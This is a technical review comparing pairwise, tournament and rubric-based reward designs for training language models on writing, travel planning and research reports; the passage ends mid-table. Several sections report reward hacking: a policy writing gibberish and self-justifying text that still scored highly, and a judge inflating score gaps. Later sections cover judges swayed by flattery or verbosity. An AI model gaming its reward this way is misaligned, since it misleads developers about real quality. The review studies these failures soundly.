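Jia and colleagues trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known preferences. For its initial training, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade 1,000 of the pairs in both orders. Claude favoured whichever response came first about 60% of the time, so they kept only the 500 pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for giving the preferred response the higher score. The judge received the full reward only if the gap was at least two points, which pushed it to score similar responses further apart.

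The policy trains with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO picks one response from the group at random as a reference, and the judge compares the group with it. A response that beats the reference gets +1, and one that loses or ties gets −1. These scores are the advantages, without GRPO's subtraction of the group mean and division by the standard deviation.

BRPO's rewards are crude in any single step. If the reference response happens to be the best in the group, the second-best gets −1 along with the worst. These errors even out over many steps. A response that would beat 80% of the others gets +1 with roughly 80% of the possible references, so BRPO in effect estimates each response's win rate with little compute. A very good or very bad reference gives nearly every response the same reward, and BRPO discards the prompt when this happens. With a group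 of 16, it keeps a prompt only if between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with a scalar reward model, which returns one number per response, combined with GRPO. They trained two policies each way: a base model with no fine-tuning and a model already fine-tuned for writing. These are the scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on their own test of 211 requests:

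| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The scalar reward model led on WritingBench both times, while the pairwise judge led on the other test both times. Jia and colleagues attribute the 8.87 to reward hacking, meaning that the policy raised its reward without writing better. Early in that run, some responses turned into gibberish, yet the policy still scored highly on WritingBench. The policy's responses were also 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained about seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request.

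That is a good reason to distrust the 8.87, but Jia and colleagues don't raise the same doubt about the 8.77. The scores on their own test come from another reward model, which was trained on preferences about that same test set. They say this model agrees well with human judgement. They also asked people to compare the two fine-tuned policies on 166 requests. People preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and saw no difference in the other 120. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The pairwise format also doesn't prevent hacking by itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with a pairwise judge that did not reason before its verdict.

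The pairwise judge was the less accurate of the two graders, even though it may have produced the better writer. On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, it picked the preferred text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, not far above chance, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model. The two arms also used different training algorithms, and only the pairwise grader wrote a critique before giving scores, so this result is not necessarily strong support for comparisons. A run with the scalar model in BRPO, giving +1 to every response that outscored the yardstick, would have helped to separate these possible causes, but Jia and colleagues report no such run.

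### How ArenaRL ranks a group

BRPO divides a group of outputs into two sets, whereas ArenaRL ranks the whole group. ArenaRL's judge receives the user's request, a rubric and two complete attempts, including the policy's reasoning and its tool calls, such as map searches and train timetable lookups. The judge scores the pair twice, once in each order, and the attempt with the higher total wins.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a good ranking without comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight. They tried five kinds of tournament:

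- In a *round robin*, every plan meets every other, and the share of wins decides the ranking. This is their standard for judging the cheaper forms.
- In *anchor-based ranking*, the policy writes one plan by always choosing its most likely next word. This plan is the anchor. Each of the other plans meets only the anchor, and the scores from those meetings decide the ranking.
- *Seeded single elimination* starts with anchor-based ranking and then holds a knockout. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so the strongest plans should not meet in the first round. Plans rank by how far they get, and their average scores separate plans that go out in the same round.
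- *Double elimination* starts from a random draw, and a plan goes out after two defeats.
- In a *Swiss system*, nobody goes out. Each round pairs plans with the same record of wins and losses, and the strength of a plan's opponents helps to break ties.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each form, using groups of eight outputs, and tested it on Open-Travel, their benchmark of 250 travel requests. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which evaluators preferred the policy's output to a fixed one from a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 16.4%. The rules of each form determine how many comparisons it requires.

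| Tournament | Comparisons, group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 | Win rate, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 15 | 31 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 80 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 62 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 62 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 496 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination came within half a point of the round robin with half the comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. But its advantage over the anchor comes entirely from one of Open-Travel's five kinds of request, the search for nearby places (69.9% against 41.3%), and each kind has only 50 tests. On the other four, the average is 24.4% for the anchor, 23.2% for the seeded knockout and 24.5% for the round robin. The knockout's seven extra comparisons may be worth making, but these results are weak evidence for that. The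 table gives better evidence for comparison in general, since even the form with the fewest comparisons raised the win rate by more than 11 points.

The last step gives the ranked outputs the evenly spaced rewards described earlier, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages. In a group of eight, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. A judge whose scores all fall between 8 and 9 therefore produces the same advantages as one that uses the whole scale, as long as both rank the outputs in the same order.

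Ranking does not remove noise, however. If eight plans are equally good, one still gets +1.53 and another −1.53. A judge's verdicts may also form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so that no ranking agrees with all of them. The method helps only to the extent that the judge's verdicts on close pairs are more accurate than chance.

### What lies behind ArenaRL's results

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The baseline was GRPO with a judge that scored one answer at a time. ArenaRL used groups of 16 for travel and writing tasks and groups of eight for deep research, where the policy searches the web and writes a report.

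| Training | Travel, win rate | Deep research, win rate | Deep research, valid outputs | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

ArenaRL's travel plans still lost to the commercial model's more often than they won, but GRPO with pointwise scores achieved nothing. Score compression could explain that failure, but so could several other differences between the two arms.

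ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls, while the baseline's judge read only the answer. The evaluators for travel and deep research read everything, so only ArenaRL was trained on the reasoning and tool calls that counted in the test.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, provides a partial control. It tests two pairwise methods that compare only final answers, using the same base and judge models as the pointwise baseline. Writing-Zero's method, which uses a random output as the reference, reached 25.8% on travel. Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair and uses each output's win rate as its reward, reached 32.2%. Comparing answers alone can thus account for about 16 of the 25 points between GRPO and ArenaRL. The rest may come from showing the judge the reasoning and tool calls, though Pref-GRPO also differs from ArenaRL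 by using win rates instead of ranks. Neither paper tests the obvious control, a pointwise judge that reads the reasoning and tool calls.

ArenaRL's evaluation also resembled its training. In both, a judge compared two attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators. A policy could therefore win by producing the kind of output Qwen3-Max tends to rate higher. Human verdicts matched the evaluators' 73.9% of the time, which does not rule this out.

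Two other results make it unlikely that shared tastes explain all of ArenaRL's lead. On the three writing benchmarks, evaluators scored the texts instead of counting wins, and ArenaRL still led by 6.7 points. *ArenaFlow* also reports results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the evaluator. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. The order is the same as before, although the scale is different and the gaps look much smaller.

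The deep research win rates need the most care because they cover only valid outputs. The GRPO policy produced valid answers to only 17 of the 100 test prompts, so its 25.2% win rate is based on 17 reports. If every missing report counted as a loss, and ignoring ties, GRPO would win about 4% of the time and ArenaRL about 64%. This makes ArenaRL look even better, but much of its lead then comes from finishing reports before running out of context, the amount of text the model can handle at once. A simple rule that gives unfinished reports no reward might have taught the GRPO policy to finish them too, and would have taken less computation than comparing reports.

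### Closer comparisons of the two formats

Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on research reports. Every arm used the same policy (Qwen2.5-7B), judge (Qwen2.5-72B), training data, number of outputs per prompt and number of training steps. The arms differed only in how the judge's feedback became a reward. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt before training, and the criteria stayed fixed.

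Their own method, Tournament-GRPO, shuffles the eight outputs and divides them into small groups, in which the judge picks the winners. Winners earn a point and advance to the next round. The whole tournament can run several times, and the total points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, become the reward. These are the scores on DeepResearch Bench after each of the first two passes through the training data:

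| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per output | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| A score for each criterion, added up | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A score for each criterion, with GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

Comparing all pairs beat every form of absolute scoring after one pass, but GDPO had caught up after two. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores separately before combining them, so a criterion on which all the outputs score nearly alike still counts. It therefore addresses compression without comparing outputs. The policy trained with a single overall score finished at 32.1, the same as the untrained policy.

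Tournament-GRPO's lead is harder to assess because its result is the best of ten settings. After two passes, the ten settings scored between 46.0 and 55.1 and averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO. Scores also changed erratically between passes. The setting that was best after one pass fell from 52.3 to 47.8, while the one that finished best had been the worst, at 41.2. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be luck. They also used the same judge to train the policies and to grade them.

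*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, which supports comparison more consistently, but in mathematics and related subjects. The test used a judge only when every output in a group received the same verifiable reward, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. The judge read the reasoning and either scored each output or compared them all in pairs. The average over six benchmarks was 46.3 without a judge, 51.3 with scores and 53.5 with comparisons.

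Zhou and colleagues also replaced the verifiable reward with a judge's grades for every group. Pointwise scores led to an average of 47.3, and a round robin modelled on ArenaRL led to 51.6. The pointwise judge in these runs could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the one in the first experiment worked similarly. This coarse scale makes ties common, and a finer one might have narrowed both gaps.

Together, these experiments and the answer-only runs in *ArenaFlow* suggest that comparing outputs usually produces a better reward than having the same judge give each output one overall score. It is much less clear whether comparison beats careful scoring of separate criteria.

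### What comparisons cost

The number of comparisons matters more because ArenaRL seems to depend on large groups. Its win rate on travel was 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. Larger groups give the policy more chances to produce an unusually good plan, but they also require many more comparisons in a full round robin.

*ArenaFlow* compares the computation three methods used for eight groups of 16 outputs. Pointwise GRPO made 128 judge calls and trained in 57 minutes, ArenaRL made 240 calls and took 76 minutes, and Pref-GRPO, which runs a full round robin, made 960 calls and took 122 minutes. ArenaRL made less than twice as many calls as GRPO but used about five times as many tokens (1.52 million against 0.29 million), because each of its calls covers two complete attempts. Its 240 calls equal one per comparison. If each comparison needs a second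 call with the outputs in the opposite order, the true number is 480.

Zhou and colleagues found another way to avoid comparing every pair. As soon as the policy finishes a new output, they compare it with the best, worst and middle outputs so far. A group of eight then takes 18 comparisons, and a group of 16 would take 42. Raw win rates would be unfair because some outputs face stronger opponents than others, so they fit a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for opponents' strength. This version scored 53.9, slightly above the full round robin's 53.5.

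The number of calls can be a poor guide to the actual time. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, pointwise scoring took 11.5 hours on average, with about eight calls per prompt. A single tournament took 59.7 hours with seven calls, and a round robin took 88.6 hours with 28. Repeating the tournament four times instead of once added 21 calls per prompt but about 13 hours, so most of the gap between pointwise scoring and the tournament must have another cause. Each call may take longer because it includes several reports, or the policies may write longer reports, but Yang and colleagues don't break the time down.

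### ArenaFlow

A ranking shows which plan won but not which of its parts deserved to. Yang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own method: its rewards do not identify specific factual errors, missing evidence or flaws in reasoning. ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's seeded knockout and gets more out of each comparison. The judge names the winner and also marks the steps that did most to win, such as finding a train that fits the budget. These steps then receive extra credit:

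$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

$A_i$ is plan $i$'s advantage, based on its rank, and $g_i^k$ runs from 0 to about 1 according to how strongly the judge credited step $k$. Wins in later rounds count for more because the opponents are stronger. In a plan with an advantage of 1.5, an ordinary step gets 1.5 and the most important one gets about 3. The formula only adds credit, and only in plans that ranked above the average, so the terrible restaurant in an otherwise good itinerary still gets +1.5.

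ArenaFlow also builds a memory of *skills*, short pieces of advice that the judge draws from comparisons involving the winning plan. For each new prompt, the system picks three skills that seem relevant and have been useful before, and adds them to the policy's instructions. A skill gains value when the judge finds that the policy used it in the decisive steps of a winning plan. The system removes any skill whose value is negative after at least five evaluations.

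*ArenaFlow* reports win rates of 55.4% on travel and 69.1% on deep research without fine-tuning on example solutions, compared with 35.9% and 54.7% for ArenaRL trained the same way. ArenaRL reached 41.8% and 64.3% after fine-tuning, so the improvement over its best results is about 14 points on travel and 5 on deep research.

Removing the extra credit for important steps lowered ArenaFlow's travel result to 48.6%, and removing the skill memory lowered it to 41.2%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the advice that the skill memory adds to the prompt. ArenaFlow uses tournament wins to decide which advice to keep, but a judge that graded plans one at a time could also write such advice, so this part of the gain is weak evidence that ranking itself helps.

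The explanations also have to be correct, since they now affect the training. Three people checked the judge's work on 200 comparisons. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, was 79.5 out of 100 for identifying the important steps and 76.1 for recognising which skills the policy had used.

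## The case for combining scores and comparisons

Some researchers combine scoring and comparison because the two fail in different ways. Judges that score outputs one at a time tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale, and ranking a group doesn't show whether all of its outputs are bad. When the two are combined, comparison makes differences between outputs easier to detect, and a fixed criterion or reference keeps the meaning of the score stable.

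### Three rewards in one project

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters to search the web and write reports with citations. They tried three rewards for report writing, and the first two failed in opposite ways.

The first reward was pointwise. A judge marked each criterion in the rubric as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The overall score was near 1 in about half of all cases, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. Xie and colleagues think the judge gave high scores because it had nothing to compare a report with. The three-step scale may also have contributed, since a report that covers a point thinly and one that covers it well can both count as "satisfied".

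For the second reward, a stronger teacher model wrote a report on each query. The judge compared the policy's report with the teacher's and gave the policy 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, the policy's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so nearly all of them got 0, whether they lost narrowly or badly.

The final design keeps a reference report but drops the verdict. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reference for each task, along with the rubric. Every rubric has the same four headings (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight), with weighted criteria for the particular task under each. The judge reads the candidate and the reference together and scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The weighted scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give a total $J$ for each report, and the candidate's score is

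$$\text{Score} = \frac{J(\text{candidate})}{J(\text{candidate}) + J(\text{reference})}$$

Suppose the four headings count equally and the reference gets 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. Its total is 0.80. A candidate with 8, 6, 7 and 5 has a total of 0.65, so its score is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.80), or 0.448. A candidate exactly as good as the reference would score 0.5.

### From the ratio to a reward

These ratios tend to sit close together, so Xie and colleagues convert them into five reward levels. A score of at least 0.5 earns 1, and the thresholds for 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 are 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425. Anything lower earns 0. With the same reference total of 0.80, six candidates would fare as follows:

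| Candidate's total | Ratio | Reward level | Under win, tie or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.407 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.448 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.467 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.484 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.529 | 1 | 1 |

A candidate reaches the successive levels at about 74%, 82%, 90% and 100% of the reference's total. The policy can therefore earn credit for improving long before it matches the reference.

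Xie and colleagues say the levels make rewards easier to separate and less sensitive to small fluctuations. The first benefit is doubtful under GRPO, which already magnifies small differences. For a group of the candidates with totals of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the levels would give almost the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22) as the raw ratios (−1.24, +0.03 and +1.21). The second benefit is more plausible, because two reports in the same band now tie, so training no longer amplifies a trivial difference between them. But a trivial difference still affects the reward when it crosses a band boundary, as with ratios of 0.449 and 0.451.

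The levels also feed into a check on citations, which is an absolute grade:

$$R = 0.75\, s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}\, s_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is the reward level, and $s_{\text{fact}}$ is the share of citations that the cited page supports, excluding those the checking model couldn't decide. A report at level 0.5 with 80% of its citations supported gets 0.375 + 0.1, or 0.475. Because the two terms are multiplied, a failed report gets no credit for accurate citations.

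The reference makes the score somewhat less sensitive to how lenient the judge is. If a lenient judge raises both totals by 10%, the ratio doesn't change. If it adds 0.1 to both, the candidate in the first example moves from 0.448 to 0.455, which is enough to lift it a level.

A fixed reference also makes it possible to set a minimum score, which a ranking alone cannot do. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained their policy to imitate another model's worked examples. They kept an open-ended example only if it scored at least 0.475, or about 90% of the reference's total.

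The largest model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above the 47.0 of OpenAI's deep research system. After imitation training, it did worse than the base model on open-ended tasks, but reinforcement learning then improved its results substantially. But the benchmark uses the same four headings as the training rubrics, which probably inflates the model's score.

It is also hard to tell how much the side-by-side reading contributed, because the final design differs from the failed pointwise reward in both its scale and its reference. A pointwise judge with a scale from 0 to 10 might have avoided some of the inflation. Xie and colleagues describe the two failures in a short list of unsuccessful attempts, without giving scores for policies trained on either reward.

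Xie and colleagues had less success combining scores and comparisons. They paired reports, labeled the one with the higher rubric score as better, and trained the policy on these preferences with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. The researchers suspect that small differences in rubric score often didn't reflect real differences in quality, a problem that converting scores into comparisons can't fix because it adds no information.

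### Judges that learn from pairs but score one output

Another way to combine the two forms is to train the judge on comparisons and then have it score each output alone. Preference labels are easier to collect than reliable absolute scores, and scoring outputs individually takes less compute than comparing them. The lay summary of *IRPM* notes that comparing 100 candidate answers can take nearly 5,000 pairwise judgements (4,950 if every pair is compared). Scoring them individually takes 100.

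A Bradley–Terry reward model already combines scores and comparisons, because it learns from comparisons between responses and then scores each response on its own. It returns only a number, whereas newer methods train a language model to write an evaluation before it gives a score.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs in which one response is preferred and the other rejected. A judge scores each response several times without seeing the other. A score for the preferred response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and a score for the rejected response earns one if it is below the preferred response's average. For example, if the preferred response averages 7.1 and the rejected one 5.2, the judge is rewarded for giving the preferred response 8.2 but not 4.3, and for giving the rejected response 4 but not 7.2. A rewarded score earns 1.2 if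 it differs from the other response's average by up to two points, and 1.4 if it differs by more.

PaTaRM's judge applies a fixed list of criteria for the type of task and adds one to three of its own for each case. It writes these after reading the response, so one could object that it may judge two responses by different criteria. Average accuracy was 81.4% with both kinds of criteria, 80.4% with only the fixed ones and 81.2% with only the generated ones.

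Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. The table gives accuracy at picking the preferred response on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and varies the style of the responses:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| 8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3% | 70.3% |
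| 8B, PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| 14B, before training | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| 14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| 14B, PaTaRM | 87.2% | 80.3% |

Bradley–Terry wins on the general test but does worse on RM-Bench than the untrained model. PaTaRM improves on both.

A more practical test is to have each judge pick the best of eight responses. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses, those picked by the 8B PaTaRM judge won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's picks and 14.2% for random picks. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, each judge's picks won about 59.9%, and random picks won 57.9%.

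Jian and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with PaTaRM as the reward. Its average on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 40.1 to 49.2, and its score on InfoBench, another instruction-following test, rose from 66.7 to 84.3. Training with Skywork, an existing Bradley–Terry model, gave 46.7 and 78.7. Skywork has a different base model and training data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. None of the policies trained with a pairwise judge, and the estimated reduction in calls compared with pairwise grading is based on counting them.

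### How close IRPM comes to a pairwise judge

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, using a method close to PaTaRM's. The judge scores the preferred and the rejected response separately, four times each. Each evaluation gets +1 if its score falls on the correct side of the other response's average and −1 otherwise. When annotators had marked one response as "much better", the score must be on the correct side by more than a point. Song and colleagues trained the judge on about 21,000 pairs, after dropping the weakest preferences and the longest inputs.

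They justify the method by extending the Bradley–Terry model. A judge that writes its reasons may give the same response 7 on one reading and 8 on another, so each response has a distribution of scores instead of a single one. The predicted probability that people prefer response $A$ becomes an average over random draws from the two distributions:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}\right]$$

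Evaluating each response four times gives 16 pairs of scores for estimating this average. IRPM's main version simplifies the calculation by comparing each score with the other response's mean score.

With the same data and the same 32-billion-parameter base model, a pairwise judge averaged 77.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding), compared with 77.1% for IRPM and 71.6% for a Bradley–Terry model. The pairwise judge led IRPM by 4.7 points on RM-Bench but trailed it by 3.5 on JudgeBench. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter judges and equal numbers of training samples, the pairwise judge led in all three settings, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Judging each output separately therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

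Scoring each response repeatedly can narrow the gap between scoring and pairwise comparison. With one evaluation per response, IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight evaluations required eight times as many readings, but it reduced ties to 0.47% and raised the 32B judge's average over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison.

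Song and colleagues tested the judge as a reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on web-based questions and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one evaluation per response, higher than with either Skywork or RRM, a pairwise judge. Four evaluations per response raised it to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, using the same amount of compute. These questions have known answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would work as a reward for essays or travel plans.

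RRM used 32 comparisons per prompt, and IRPM used eight evaluations. With four evaluations per response, IRPM also makes 32 calls, so its best result came without any saving in calls over RRM. Song and colleagues also timed three kinds of reward model on the same hardware:

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 | 38 | 59 |
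| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 | 108 | 168 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 129 |

IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge but saves 39 hours overall. Developers who reuse IRPM for a second policy save another 61 hours. Bradley–Terry is much faster than either, so the case for choosing IRPM over it depends on IRPM's higher accuracy and written reasons.

Like CE-RM's scores, IRPM's scores are less absolute than they look. Song and colleagues claim consistency mainly for ranking responses to the same prompt. The instructions give the judge a starting point by describing each part of the scale (8 to 10 is "excellent", for example), but there are no labelled scores to correct the judge if it gives a mediocre response an 8.

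### How far apart the scores should be

When comparisons train a judge to separate two responses, the training needs to define how much separation is enough. Song and colleagues tried a version of IRPM whose reward kept growing with the gap between the scores. Training collapsed because the judge could always increase its reward by moving the two scores further apart, even when their order was already correct. GRPO's normalisation made this worse.

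Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found the same problem in a judge for generated and edited images. In what they call score polarisation, the scores of preferred images move towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom, until the judge rarely uses the grades in between. A judge that uses only two grades is of little use for ranking a group of eight decent images, because many of them will get the same grade.

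Their remedy caps the reward. Each evaluation earns 1 if its score differs from the other image's average by more than a set margin in the right direction, and 0 otherwise, so widening the gap further earns nothing more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is 0.05 for generated images and zero for edited ones.

Bai and colleagues also use absolute labels, unlike the reinforcement-learning stages of PaTaRM and IRPM. They first train their judge on about 48,000 images with criteria, verdicts and scores written by a language model and reviewed by experts. They then train it on about 4,000 preference pairs to improve its ability to distinguish small differences, because two edited images may both follow the instruction and deserve high scores even though one edit blends into the scene much better.

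Most of the improvement came from the absolute labels. On one benchmark of generated images, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.8% after the first stage and to 67.9% after the second. On the matching benchmark for edited images, it rose from 30.9% to 53.0% and then to 58.2%. The figures for generated images leave out ties, so they may overstate how well the judge separates close pairs.

The judge's scores also compressed less than EditScore's during policy training. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9%, against 50.5% with EditScore, which is eight times as large. The two trained policies scored almost the same, at 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another. Matching a much larger judge is impressive, but keeping more of the spread didn't visibly improve the results.

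The evidence on margins isn't entirely consistent. Jian and colleagues found that their 8B judge collapsed late in training when every correct margin received the same reward of 1.3, regardless of size. They blame reward hacking, since a tiny margin was enough for full credit. But IRPM's main version also gives a fixed reward, and it was among the most stable versions Song and colleagues tried. It is unclear whether a large margin deserves extra credit, but none of the three teams ended up using a reward that keeps growing with the margin.

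### Comparisons that supply the criteria

Comparing answers can also help a judge write a rubric. A prompt in *Open Rubric System* (2026) gives a judge a user's question and two answers. The judge first lists red lines on safety, instructions and facts, then describes how the answers differ and how much each difference matters. It then writes criteria based on these differences, with a reason for each, and must word them as absolute standards that make sense without the two answers. If one travel plan gives train times and the other doesn't, the criterion should be "gives the departure time of every train".

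Comparisons may catch faults that the person writing a rubric didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies this idea by comparing pairs of responses to find new criteria during training, when the original rubric may no longer suit the policy's responses. The method improved scores by up to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard over training with human-written rubrics alone.

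### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI combined comparisons with written criteria for its open model Kimi K2. The model grades its own outputs on tasks without a verifiable reward, and the paper *Kimi K2* describes writing a research report as a typical example.

*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of open and in-house preference data to make it a competent critic. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another copy of it used three rubrics to compare pairs of these answers. According to a summary of *Kimi K2*, the critic ranks all the answers to a prompt through these comparisons.

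The core rubric covers the main qualities that Moonshot wanted, such as clarity and conversational fluency. A second rubric sets rules, and a third comes from human annotators. Two of the rules are that an answer shouldn't open with praise and shouldn't justify itself, according to a guide to the model by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The rule against self-justification targets the kind of text that appeared in Writing-Zero's scalar-reward run.

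K2 also uses verifiable rewards to keep the critic accurate. centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, another guide from a hosting company, explains that results on tasks with checkable answers continually refine the critic while the policy trains. The critic can therefore improve with the policy, whereas a fixed judge may fall behind.

This design combines absolute written criteria with relative verdicts, and it uses checkable tasks to ground the critic in something other than its own judgments. That grounding is weaker for open-ended work, because a critic that gets better at spotting a wrong sum doesn't necessarily get better at spotting a shallow essay. K2 is also both the policy and the critic, so a fault it can't detect in its own writing may survive both stages. Moonshot's choice shows that a developer of large models found the combination practical, but a controlled comparison with pointwise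 scores would be stronger evidence.

### Inherited faults and ageing references

Critics can object that a method combining scores and comparisons may have the weaknesses of both. QUEST's judge reads two reports at once, so it is prone to position bias, and it still depends on someone choosing the right criteria and weights. PaTaRM and IRPM avoid that bias, but their scores can tie and don't correspond to a fixed level of quality. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the preference data still limits their judge.

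The choice depends on which drawback matters most in a given project. With IRPM, for example, the judge is slightly less accurate but the training run is much shorter. That tradeoff would probably suit a team that trains many policies with one judge, but might not suit a team that trains one policy and wants every point of accuracy.

References also cause a problem because they stay fixed while the policy changes. In QUEST, a report earns no reward unless its total reaches about 74% of the reference's. If every report in a group falls short, every advantage is zero, which is also how the win, tie or lose reward failed. Training the policy first to imitate examples that reached about 90% should make this less likely, but it could still happen on hard tasks.

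At the other end, once every report in a group matches its reference, they all reach the top level, and the reward reduces to $0.75 + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}$. The policy can then improve its reward only by citing sources more accurately. Making the reports more insightful doesn't raise the reward, even if they are still far from the best a person could write.

The reward levels cause part of this ceiling. Developers could add levels above 0.5, since the raw ratio would still distinguish a report with a total of 0.90 from one with 0.80. They could also replace the reference with a better one, but that would change what a score of 0.5 means. Writing-Zero's reference, a random output from the current group, improves automatically as the policy improves, but it doesn't provide a fixed standard.

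## Can AI judges see small differences without being swayed by style?

Scoring, ranking and the methods that combine them all need a judge that can detect small differences in quality without being swayed by style. For example, one of two similar travel plans might leave the grandmother time to rest, while the other calls itself the perfect day out. A good judge rewards the rest time and ignores the self-praise. Comparing the plans side by side may help a judge detect the rest time, but it may also make the judge more likely to reward the self-praise. Researchers have mostly tested this on fixed texts, without training a policy.

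### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied *distractors*, features that are irrelevant to the criterion a judge is told to apply but may sway it anyway. They chose assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (long, elaborate wording) and sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement). They call a judge distracted if adding such a feature changes its evaluation of an output that still meets the criterion as well as before.

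The judges were four open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. In the pairwise format, the judge read two outputs in both orders and could choose either one or a tie. In the absolute format, it read one output at a time and graded it from 1 to 7. The final score was the average of the seven possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

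The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions with answers from six language models. For each pair of answers, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which one the judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer with one of the distractors, under instructions to leave facts, figures and even errors alone. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. These are the averages over the three distractors:

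| Judge | Flips with absolute scores | Flips with pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% |
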